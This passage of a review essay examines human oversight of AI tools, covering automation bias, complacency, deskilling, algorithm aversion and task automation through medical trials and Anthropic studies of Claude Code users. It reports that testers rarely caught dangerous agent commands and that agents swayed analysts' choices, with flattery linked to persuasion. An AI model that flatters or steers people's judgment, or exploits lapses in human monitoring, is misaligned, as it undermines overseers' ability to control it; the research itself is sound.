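Specialists can judge each case for themselves, so one might expect them to notice errors without feedback. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI.

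The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. In the last block, they paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong. The published procedure includes no feedback on whether a classification was correct.

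The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so they must still have followed it 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the physicians had to classify each recording themselves before they saw the AI's recommendation. This is a common proposal for keeping people from simply adopting a machine's answer, and Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so a gap of that size in a single block could be due to chance. The trial therefore provides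 no evidence that judging first helps, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

As the AI deteriorated, physicians in the judge-first group did not become significantly less accurate in their own first classifications, but they did become less confident in them. Their confidence dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. They apparently mistook the growing disagreement with the AI for a sign that they were getting worse.

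When a physician disagreed with the AI on a single recording, it was reasonable to infer from what the researchers had said that the AI was right. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right about 89% of the time. At those rates, though, they should disagree on only 27% of recordings, or about three in a block of ten. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree whenever the physician is right, which is on seven or eight recordings out of ten. Physicians who kept count would have had good reason to suspect a fault, even without being told any correct answers.

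The trial doesn't show how quickly doctors would notice an ordinary malfunction. The accuracy of real software rarely falls from 90% to zero in 40 cases, and the mismatched sounds and images in the last block may themselves have confused people. Doctors at work can also examine the patient, which might help them notice a malfunction, but they are often tired and short of time, which would make it harder.

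### Habit or lack of information?

A doctor who keeps accepting an automated system's wrong results might be acting out of habit, regardless of how earlier cases turned out, or might have no information that would change her mind. Feedback helps if she lacks information, but if she already gets feedback and ignores it, she may need it in another form, such as a running score.

Most of the reliability estimates that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed did not change after feedback. Those that did change moved about 95% as far as a Bayesian's would have. The average across all the estimates was only about half the Bayesian amount because it included the many that did not change. The 95% figure probably overstates how much people learn from feedback, since they may report a change only when it is large.

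Some of this looks like habit. People who never changed their estimate in 30 trials saw results as surprising as everyone else's, so they had reason to change it. But many people who kept the same estimate throughout one of the three tasks changed it in another. Neither knowledge of AI nor a general tendency to trust automation predicted who would keep the same estimate. Biswas and colleagues also warn that an unchanged estimate does not prove that the person's belief stayed the same.

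People changed their estimates about as often after problems they had delegated to the AI (30%) as after problems they had not (33%). Accepting a recommendation therefore did not seem to stop people from learning, as long as they found out afterwards whether it was right. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, adding feedback was also enough to change whom people followed, so the failure there was probably due more to lack of information than to habit.

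### Where experience can calibrate trust

Berger and colleagues note that people learn well when feedback is accurate and timely and when they can see the features that predict the outcome. To learn when to trust a machine, people therefore need to find out soon whether a recommendation was right, and they need to be able to see errors even in recommendations they accepted. The machine must also stay the same long enough for its past performance to help them predict whether its next output will be right.

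A weather forecaster who uses a computer model to predict tomorrow's rain finds out within a day whether the model was right. Her forecast doesn't affect the weather, so she can see the model's mistakes even when she accepts its predictions. If the model changes only occasionally, she can develop a useful sense of when to doubt it. A delivery driver using a navigation system on familiar roads is in a similar position, as is a plant operator who can measure the product as it comes off the line.

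Other jobs lack one or more of these conditions. A loan officer may wait years for a default and never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A parole board doesn't see how the prisoners it keeps in custody would have behaved if released, and a recruiter doesn't see how candidates who never got an interview would have performed. A radiologist who screens healthy people may learn of a missed cancer only long afterwards, or never. Jones and colleagues add financial, dietary and career advice, where results come late and depend on much besides the advice.

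Late feedback can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people play a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for defence and one for attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw a final score at the end. They did best when they launched their defending aircraft late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured launching them immediately, in a batch. After a bad game, players often changed little about their defence and delayed their attack instead, which mattered less. The score was accurate, but it reflected many decisions made with two advisers, and players blamed the wrong adviser. The sample was small, but Parakh and Feigh see the same structure in military planning, air traffic control and emergency response.

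An emergency doctor who uses software to detect haemorrhages gets quick feedback on only some of its errors. She discovers a false alarm as soon as she looks closely at the scan, but a missed bleed may not be discovered until after the patient has left. She could therefore become good at rejecting false alarms while learning almost nothing about misses. To correct this, her hospital could have a second reader check a random sample of the scans on which she accepted the software's result, and tell her what they found. The hospital would have to start a new sample after each major software update.

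People never learn whether some recommendations were right, including many about strategy or personal life. For such cases, Vardi and Sedoc propose testing whether the recommendation is stable. They ask a language model the same question repeatedly, then reword it without changing its meaning, then add plausible details, and finally move to broader or related situations. A recommendation that changes at either of the first two steps gets no support, and one that passes all four gets the strongest rating. In most of the models they tested, people agreed more on recommendations with higher ratings. However, a model that is consistently wrong would pass every step.

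## Complacency and loss of skill after a good record

A doctor whose haemorrhage-detection software has been right for months will probably look less closely at the scans it clears. *Complacency* means checking a machine less because it has usually worked. It is a way of working, whereas automation bias is a kind of mistake, such as following the machine's wrong output or missing a problem it did not flag.

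Complacency and automation bias can each occur without the other. If the doctor approves fifty scans without opening them and the software was right about all fifty, she has been complacent but has made no error. If she studies a scan for five minutes, notices a suspicious bright patch, and dismisses it because the software gave a low probability of a bleed, she has checked thoroughly but still shown automation bias. In the first case she needs time or a reason to look at the scans, and in the second she needs better grounds for trusting her own reading.

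Calling someone complacent also implies that they should have checked more. The operators in Muir and Moray's experiments monitored the automation less as they came to trust it, which may have been a sensible use of their attention. That depends on what extra checks would have found and how much time and attention they would have taken.

### Bainbridge on the work that automation leaves behind

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job leaves people with the part they are least prepared for. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In a process plant, these tasks are mainly watching the automatic controls and taking over when the controls fail.

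People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Taking over is also hard, because it requires manual skills, which fade without practice, and a feel for the current state of the plant, which operators get by controlling it. Some operators of manually run plants came in up to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. An operator who takes over from an automatic system may have only minutes, and the job is usually harder than normal because something has already gone wrong.

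Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking people to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do. If the machine uses more data than they can take in, they can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

The first operators of automated plants had learned their skills by running plants manually. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have that experience. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

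A hospital could recreate this problem by letting the haemorrhage software handle the easy scans and pass only the doubtful ones to a doctor. She would no longer see ordinary scans, hundreds of which taught her what a healthy brain looks like. But she would have an advantage over the plant operator, because a scan does not change while she reads it and she can examine it from the beginning. Bainbridge's paper does not estimate how quickly skills fade, which experiments would need to measure.

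### When checking is not worth its cost

People can reduce their checking for good reasons. Suppose that a machine is wrong 1% of the time, that an error which gets through costs $500, and that a check finds 80% of errors. The average saving from a check is

0.01 × $500 × 0.80 = $4

If the check takes $5 worth of someone's time, they should skip it. More generally, a check pays only if

p · L · d > c

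where p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the loss from an uncaught error, d is the probability that the check finds the error, and c is the cost of the check. This assumes that correcting an error costs nothing once someone has found it.

With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile when p falls below 1.25%. Someone who starts from a uniform prior in the Beta model and sees only successes will reach that point after 79 cases. But if the software is wrong 2% of the time, each check is worth $8, and about one user in five would see 79 correct cases in a row and stop checking too early.

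The formula also leaves out what a person learns from a check. Someone who expects to use the software for thousands more cases should keep checking longer than the formula implies, or at least check a random sample.

A more accurate machine can let more errors through if its user stops checking the output. At a 2% error rate, she checks everything and misses a fifth of the errors, so 0.4% of outputs stay wrong. If the manufacturer halves the error rate to 1%, she stops checking and 1% of outputs stay wrong. She is still better off, because her average cost per case falls from $7 ($5 for the check and $2 for missed errors) to $5, all from missed errors.

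This is fine if the $500 is the whole loss. But if each error also costs a customer $2,000, a check at the 1% error rate is worth $20 in total, four times its cost, but still only $4 to the person who decides whether to do it. The improved machine then raises the total cost per case from $15 to $25. A doctor is in a similar position with a missed bleed, since the patient suffers most of the harm. Conversely, an employee who would lose her job over a $500 mistake may do checks that waste money.

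*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict more fully. A worker chooses how much of a task to delegate to an AI and how much effort to spend verifying the result, and she has to redo the task if she finds an error. In the main numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to her institution. The institution also gives her effort only 30% of the weight she gives it. She may therefore verify less than the institution would like, even though she is fully rational and knows exactly how reliable the AI is.

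Workers in the model also differ in how well they find errors, and a tiny difference in this ability can change their behaviour abruptly. One worker verifies what she delegates, while a slightly less able colleague delegates everything and verifies nothing. If real workplaces behave like this, a manager who sees one employee checking carefully can't assume that a similar employee checks almost as much. But Huang and colleagues derived these results mathematically, and it is still unknown how common such sudden changes are in practice.

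### How users of Claude Code check its work

New users of Claude Code let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

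Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, perhaps with a better sense of when they need to. Software suits this approach because people can test the result before they release it.

The same figures could also reflect less scrutiny. Someone who approves every action can reject each one, while an experienced user lets about 91% of turns run without interrupting. Interruptions could rise even if people paid less attention, because users who no longer approve actions can stop the agent midway only by interrupting it. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because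 the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

Experience may not have caused either change. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the report's publication in February was using the product about five times a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

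Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is consistent with people relaxing their supervision because the agent had improved. But Claude also judged whether the tasks had succeeded, so the success rate would not reflect errors that both it and the users missed.

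In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous actions. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment and approve or reject an agent's actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automated check that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

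The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like complacency setting in within hours, though people who click through requests quickly also reach their fiftieth sooner, which may explain some of the drop. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the check in the earlier example would save 68 cents instead of $4.

Human approval would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the check missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, which suggests that the two tended to miss the same commands, although this comparison relies on only 6 catches.

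The study's artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they did not know what the study was measuring. They also had no code or data of their own to lose. In the formula, L was close to zero for them, so not reading the requests closely was a rational choice, and the study can't distinguish that from complacency. An engineer working on her company's live database might do much better.

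Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that users of the automated check at companies that adopted it produce about 25% more code changes. The main comparison also counts only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Judging the automated check therefore requires knowing how often it stops harmless work. At Gusto, a payroll software company, it blocked something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure does not measure how many of the blocked actions were harmless.

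In ordinary use, people approve 97% of individual actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Like the Durham officers' frequent agreement with their tool, the 97% is weak evidence of complacency by itself, since most actions are safe. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. The 39% shows that people using the same product can exercise judgement when a decision is worth thinking about. A plan takes longer to read than a single command, but reading it may prevent hours of wasted work. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so a rejection does not necessarily mean that they found an error.

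People may not judge independently even when they are asked only about the larger decisions. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code for a realistic statistical analysis. For each of four choices of method, the researchers randomly assigned the agent to favour one of two reasonable options. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent argued against a preference they had already stated, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

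Neither option was wrong, so this was not automation bias, but the analysts often did not notice the agent's influence. About half thought their final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. An analyst in that position would feel she was overseeing the agent even while it made most of her decisions.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran two trials of automation bias among doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the first, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations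 for three of the cases. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

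The lower scores may not be evidence of automation bias, since a textbook with three wrong pages would probably have lowered them too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Doctors may therefore follow wrong advice from a machine for the same reasons they follow it from a colleague.

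This is a good objection to the idea that people defer especially to machines, but wrong advice harms patients whatever its source. Software also advises on far more cases than any colleague could, and it may repeat the same error in many hospitals.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 14-point gap may come from help that the second group didn't get, rather than harm from the errors. Sánchez adds that all the physicians had received the training, so the trial shows that trained doctors can be misled but not whether training helps.

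In a smaller study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms both with and without prompts from an AI. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers saw the same images both times, so the absence of a prompt evidently led them to overlook cancers they could otherwise have found. However, the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so the effect could be quite different in ordinary screening.

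In another experiment in the same review, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which established the AI's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. As in the heart-sound trial, the suggestions were wrong much more often than those of software that hospitals actually use.

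*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports the second trial, which tested a way to reduce the problem. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, again with deliberate errors in three. Half also saw a nudge, a prompt designed to influence their behaviour without restricting their choices. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings averaged the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

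The nudge probably gave the physicians new information as well as making them pay attention. A red light based on the output of three other models is evidence about the case, much like a second opinion. Unlike a general warning to be careful, it signals which recommendations deserve a closer look. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

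The traffic light may work less well outside the trial. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may detect such errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. A doctor who finds the light usually right may also become complacent about it.

### Do people lose skills they no longer use?

Complacency about a machine could do lasting harm if people lose the ability to do the work themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. Endoscopists look especially for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

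Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez reviews, compared examinations that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). But the study had no comparison group that never used AI, so a change in the patients or in how the clinics worked could also have caused the fall.

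*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 examinations by 13 endoscopists in Norway. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations that found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 mm or more.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
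|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped inexperienced endoscopists while they used it and made no significant difference to experienced ones. Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Individually, six endoscopists found polyps less often than before, five more often, and two about as often.

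The two studies can both be right, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for other patients when they performed the examinations without it, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people have worked without AI for a while. People who are used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively when there is no box. In an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues cite, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when they used AI. Searching less actively would be a change of habit rather than a loss of the ability to recognise an adenoma, and habits may recover faster.

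The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For experienced endoscopists, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. These endoscopists had also each performed only about 180 examinations with AI, which is little exposure compared with a career. The inexperienced endoscopists were still learning, so normal improvement could have hidden some harm from relying on the AI.

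Even if endoscopists lose some skill, patients could still benefit overall while the AI is on. In a trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, AI raised adenoma detection from 40.4% to 54.8%, a bigger change than the fall in Poland. But unaided skill matters when the system breaks down or misses a growth. Clinics could measure it by having endoscopists perform some examinations without AI and tracking what they find. Sánchez recommends evaluating such audits as a safety measure. The audits would also give endoscopists some of the regular practice that Bainbridge thought operators needed.

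## Algorithm aversion and the rejection of good advice

A doctor can also make the opposite mistake and reject software that reads scans better than she does. *Algorithm aversion* means rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of less accurate human judgement, whether one's own or someone else's. An algorithm here is any fixed procedure that turns data into a forecast or decision, from a simple formula to the haemorrhage software.

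A person can be more accurate than a machine with a better average record when they know something relevant about the case that the machine doesn't. Suppose the software is right on 91% of scans and the doctor on 89%. It flags a bright patch as blood, but she knows the patient was injected with contrast dye an hour ago, which can look the same. The software has only the images, so its average record is a poor guide to this scan, and she may well be right to override it. If she overrides it only because it missed an unrelated bleed last week, she is showing algorithm aversion. A bail judge may also know something about a defendant that a risk score leaves out, but we need separate evidence to tell whether such knowledge improves decisions.

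A high override rate alone does not show algorithm aversion. Researchers also have to establish that the machine performs better than people and that people have no information that the machine lacks.

### Losing confidence in the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) met both conditions in five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, the task was to predict the percentile of their class in which MBA students had finished, using their application data. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data.

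The researchers randomly assigned 361 people to four groups. In a first stage covering 15 students, one group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, another made their own forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, earning a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They chose before seeing those students, so they could not be reacting to something unusual about a particular case.

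People who had seen the model's results chose it less often than people who had not, as did those in the three other experiments that made this comparison. Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model beat the human. They were still among the least likely to choose it. In the first experiment, people would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts and $1.38 from their own.

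Some of their disappointment was reasonable. The model's forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles, while someone who guessed the 50th percentile every time would be off by about 25. In another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got 6. The human forecasters did worse in both tasks, yet people did not lose as much confidence in them. In the MBA experiment, confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.63 among those who had seen both human and model forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was almost the same in the two groups, at 2.70 and 2.66.

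People may have stayed with the less accurate human forecaster because they expected humans to improve. They rated humans above the model at learning from mistakes and getting better with practice. But people barely improved in the second experiment, where their average error went from 29.1 percentiles over 15 forecasts with feedback to 28.6 over the next ten.

Pride in their own forecasts does not fully explain why people reject the model. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, and seeing the model's errors still made them less likely to choose the model.

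### How a little control changes the choice

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict 20 school students' percentiles on a maths test, and told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and when they could replace up to 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

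A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | none |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles can do little to correct it when it is typically off by 17.5. People seem to have cared more about having some say in the result, however small, than about being able to correct large errors.

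In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of forecasts. In the first round, the researchers had some people use the model unchanged and let others adjust it. Those who could adjust it were more satisfied and thought better of the model relative to themselves, even after they learned how far off their forecasts had been. For the second round, 30% of this group chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Being able to override a machine can therefore build trust in it. Part of the gap may have arisen because the people who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own, so they were not reminded how hard the task was.

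Adjusting the model's forecasts did little to improve accuracy. In the second round, people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2 percentiles on average. Those who could adjust it by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, a difference that could easily be chance. People who adjusted it freely were off by 20.3, and those who used only their own forecasts were off by 24.5.

Limited control can still improve the average result, because more people then use the model. Combining these errors with the shares in the table gives a rough estimate:

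- Model unchanged: 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5 = 21.5
- Adjustments of up to 10 percentiles: 0.71 × 17.9 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 19.8
- Free adjustment, if 71% again chose the model: 0.71 × 20.3 + 0.29 × 24.5 = 21.5

If people could adjust the model's forecasts freely, their changes would cancel the whole benefit of getting more people to use it. An experiment with the airline task in an earlier draft of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* fits this estimate. Letting people overrule 10 of 20 forecasts raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but did not improve accuracy.

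A hospital could apply this by letting doctors adjust the haemorrhage software's probability by a few points. Doctors might then use the software more and diagnose better as a result, even if their adjustments were worthless. But control could also make them more willing to accept bad software, because the trust it creates does not depend on the software's quality. In a supplementary experiment, people were also more willing to use the forecasts of an earlier participant with no expertise if they could modify them.

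### When people prefer an algorithm's advice

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a preference in the other direction. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. He weighed 164. Some people read that an algorithm had calculated the figure from earlier participants' estimates, and others that it was the average of those estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

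weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Logg and colleagues found that identical advice carried more weight with participants who believed an algorithm had produced it. They measured how far people moved from their first estimate toward the advice. Someone who guessed 183 pounds, was advised 163 and changed the guess to 173 had moved 50% of the way. On average, people moved 45% of the way toward the algorithm's advice and 30% toward other people's. The advice also had more influence when attributed to an algorithm in predictions of songs' chart positions (37% against 21%) and of whom a stranger would find attractive (38% against 26%). The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

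People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still use it too little. In another experiment, participants knew that the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates and that the human advice came from one person. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 34% and the person's advice 24%. According to Logg and colleagues, participants would have been most accurate if they had weighted the algorithm's advice at about 100% and the person's at 50%.

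The main difference from the 2015 experiments is that Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst's participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it at least as often as the human. Both teams gave the airline task to people recruited online, which allows a rough comparison. With no information about the model's errors, 66% of Logg's participants chose it over their own estimate. In the draft experiment, where people knew the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts. The samples differed, and Logg's participants were choosing for one forecast instead of 20, but just knowing the size of a model's errors may be enough to put some people off.

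Participants were also more likely to choose the model over another participant (88%) than over themselves (66%). Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore confidence in one's own judgement.

Experts may have more confidence in their own judgment than lay people do. Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals on questions such as whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people, so they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms in particular. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people who received the algorithm's advice, though this comparison rests on only three events.

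The type of task is a less convincing explanation. In older studies that Logg and colleagues review, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. But participants in Logg and colleagues' own studies preferred the algorithm even to predict romantic attraction. People may accept a formula's prediction of someone else's taste more readily than its advice about their own.

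### What has changed with current AI

These three papers began the debate with statistical models that gave only a number. Language models can also argue for their advice, and in 2026 Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was much more persuasive than a message that only named the recommended answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. Reliance on the AI started higher than reliance on human advisers, as Logg's results would suggest, and fell when people saw the AI make errors, as Dietvorst's would suggest.

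Other recent work, including the trials of doctors who received wrong advice, has found more evidence that people accept too much advice than that they reject too much. This is partly because of how researchers design the experiments. Inserting errors into a machine's recommendations and counting how many people follow them measures over-reliance, but shows little about how often people reject good advice.

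### AI stethoscopes in British general practice

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether people avoid a machine because they distrust it. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive AI stethoscopes or to carry on as usual. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical activity, then gives separate yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart (a sign of heart failure), an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease.

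After 12 months, the practices with AI stethoscopes had not found more heart failure than the other practices. Their rate of new diagnoses was 0.94 times that of the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). They had hardly used the device. The 972 clinicians who used it recorded 12,725 examinations, about 13 each. Even if each examination was of a different patient, they reached fewer than 2% of the 701,933 patients on their practices' lists. After a year, 70% of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026).

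Doctors had a possible reason to distrust the device, because two-thirds of the people it flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. Dietvorst's results suggest that seeing so many flagged patients cleared by further tests could put a doctor off the device. It could still be useful, though. If 5% of the patients she examined had heart failure, those it flagged would have a one-in-three chance of having it, almost seven times the average risk.

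But with about 13 examinations each, most clinicians can't have seen many false alarms. The reasons they gave also point to workload. Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* reports Kelshiker's explanation that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps and did not connect well with their record systems. Pillay's *The algorithm is not enough* reports that clinicians had to enter results by hand, and that they ranked a connection to patient records above financial incentives as a way to increase use.

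Workload is therefore the better-supported explanation, although distrust may have contributed. Doctors may find it easier to say they lacked time than to say they doubted an approved device. The two causes can also combine, since a doctor who expects little benefit from a device will put up with less extra work to use it.

It is also unclear whether the doctors rejected anything better than their own judgement, as algorithm aversion requires. Medcalf reports nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses among patients examined with the device as among those who were not. However, the trial's 2025 protocol let clinicians decide when to use the device, and they probably chose patients who already had symptoms. StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, points out that an AI stethoscope has to do better than a doctor with an ordinary one.

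A further trial could help separate workload from distrust as explanations by connecting the device to patient records in a random half of practices. If doctors there used it much more and acted on its alarms, workload was probably the main obstacle. If they recorded more examinations but dismissed the alarms without further tests, distrust would be more likely.

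## Augmentation and replacement of human work

General practices may have given up on the AI stethoscope because it added steps to a consultation. Employers usually buy a machine to save work, which it can do in two ways. *Augmentation* means using a machine to make a person more productive at tasks they still do. *Replacement*, which economists usually call automation, means using a machine to do a task a person used to do. Software that highlights suspect regions while a doctor reads a scan augments her. If the software clears normal scans without a doctor opening them, it replaces her at that task, and she can no longer override its mistakes.

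### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation often treat a job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, writes reports, discusses results with surgeons, takes tissue samples and trains junior doctors. A machine might replace her at writing reports, make her faster at reading scans and leave the rest of her work unchanged. She would still have a job, though her hospital might need more or fewer radiologists.

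A worker's pay depends on which tasks a machine takes over. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that if it takes over the tasks that need little expertise, the remaining work becomes more specialised, so wages may rise while employment falls. If it takes over the expert tasks, more people can do the remaining work, so wages may fall while employment rises. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) applied this idea to the tasks people already give Claude. Property managers would lose bookkeeping but keep contract negotiations, while travel agents would lose itinerary planning but keep printing tickets and collecting payments. However, the paper measured skill by years of schooling, which is not the same as expertise. For example, an electrician needs little schooling to wire a circuit breaker, but few other people can do it safely.

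The tasks a machine can't do may also limit how much it helps. A teacher who plans lessons twice as fast still spends as long in the classroom. Anthropic estimated that current AI could raise annual growth in US labour productivity by 1.8 percentage points for a decade, but by only 0.7 to 0.9 points if the tasks within a job are poor substitutes for one another. Gans and Goldfarb, whom Anthropic cites, argue that partial automation can raise workers' income because the remaining tasks become more valuable, at least until a machine can do the whole job.

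### A case that takes ten hours

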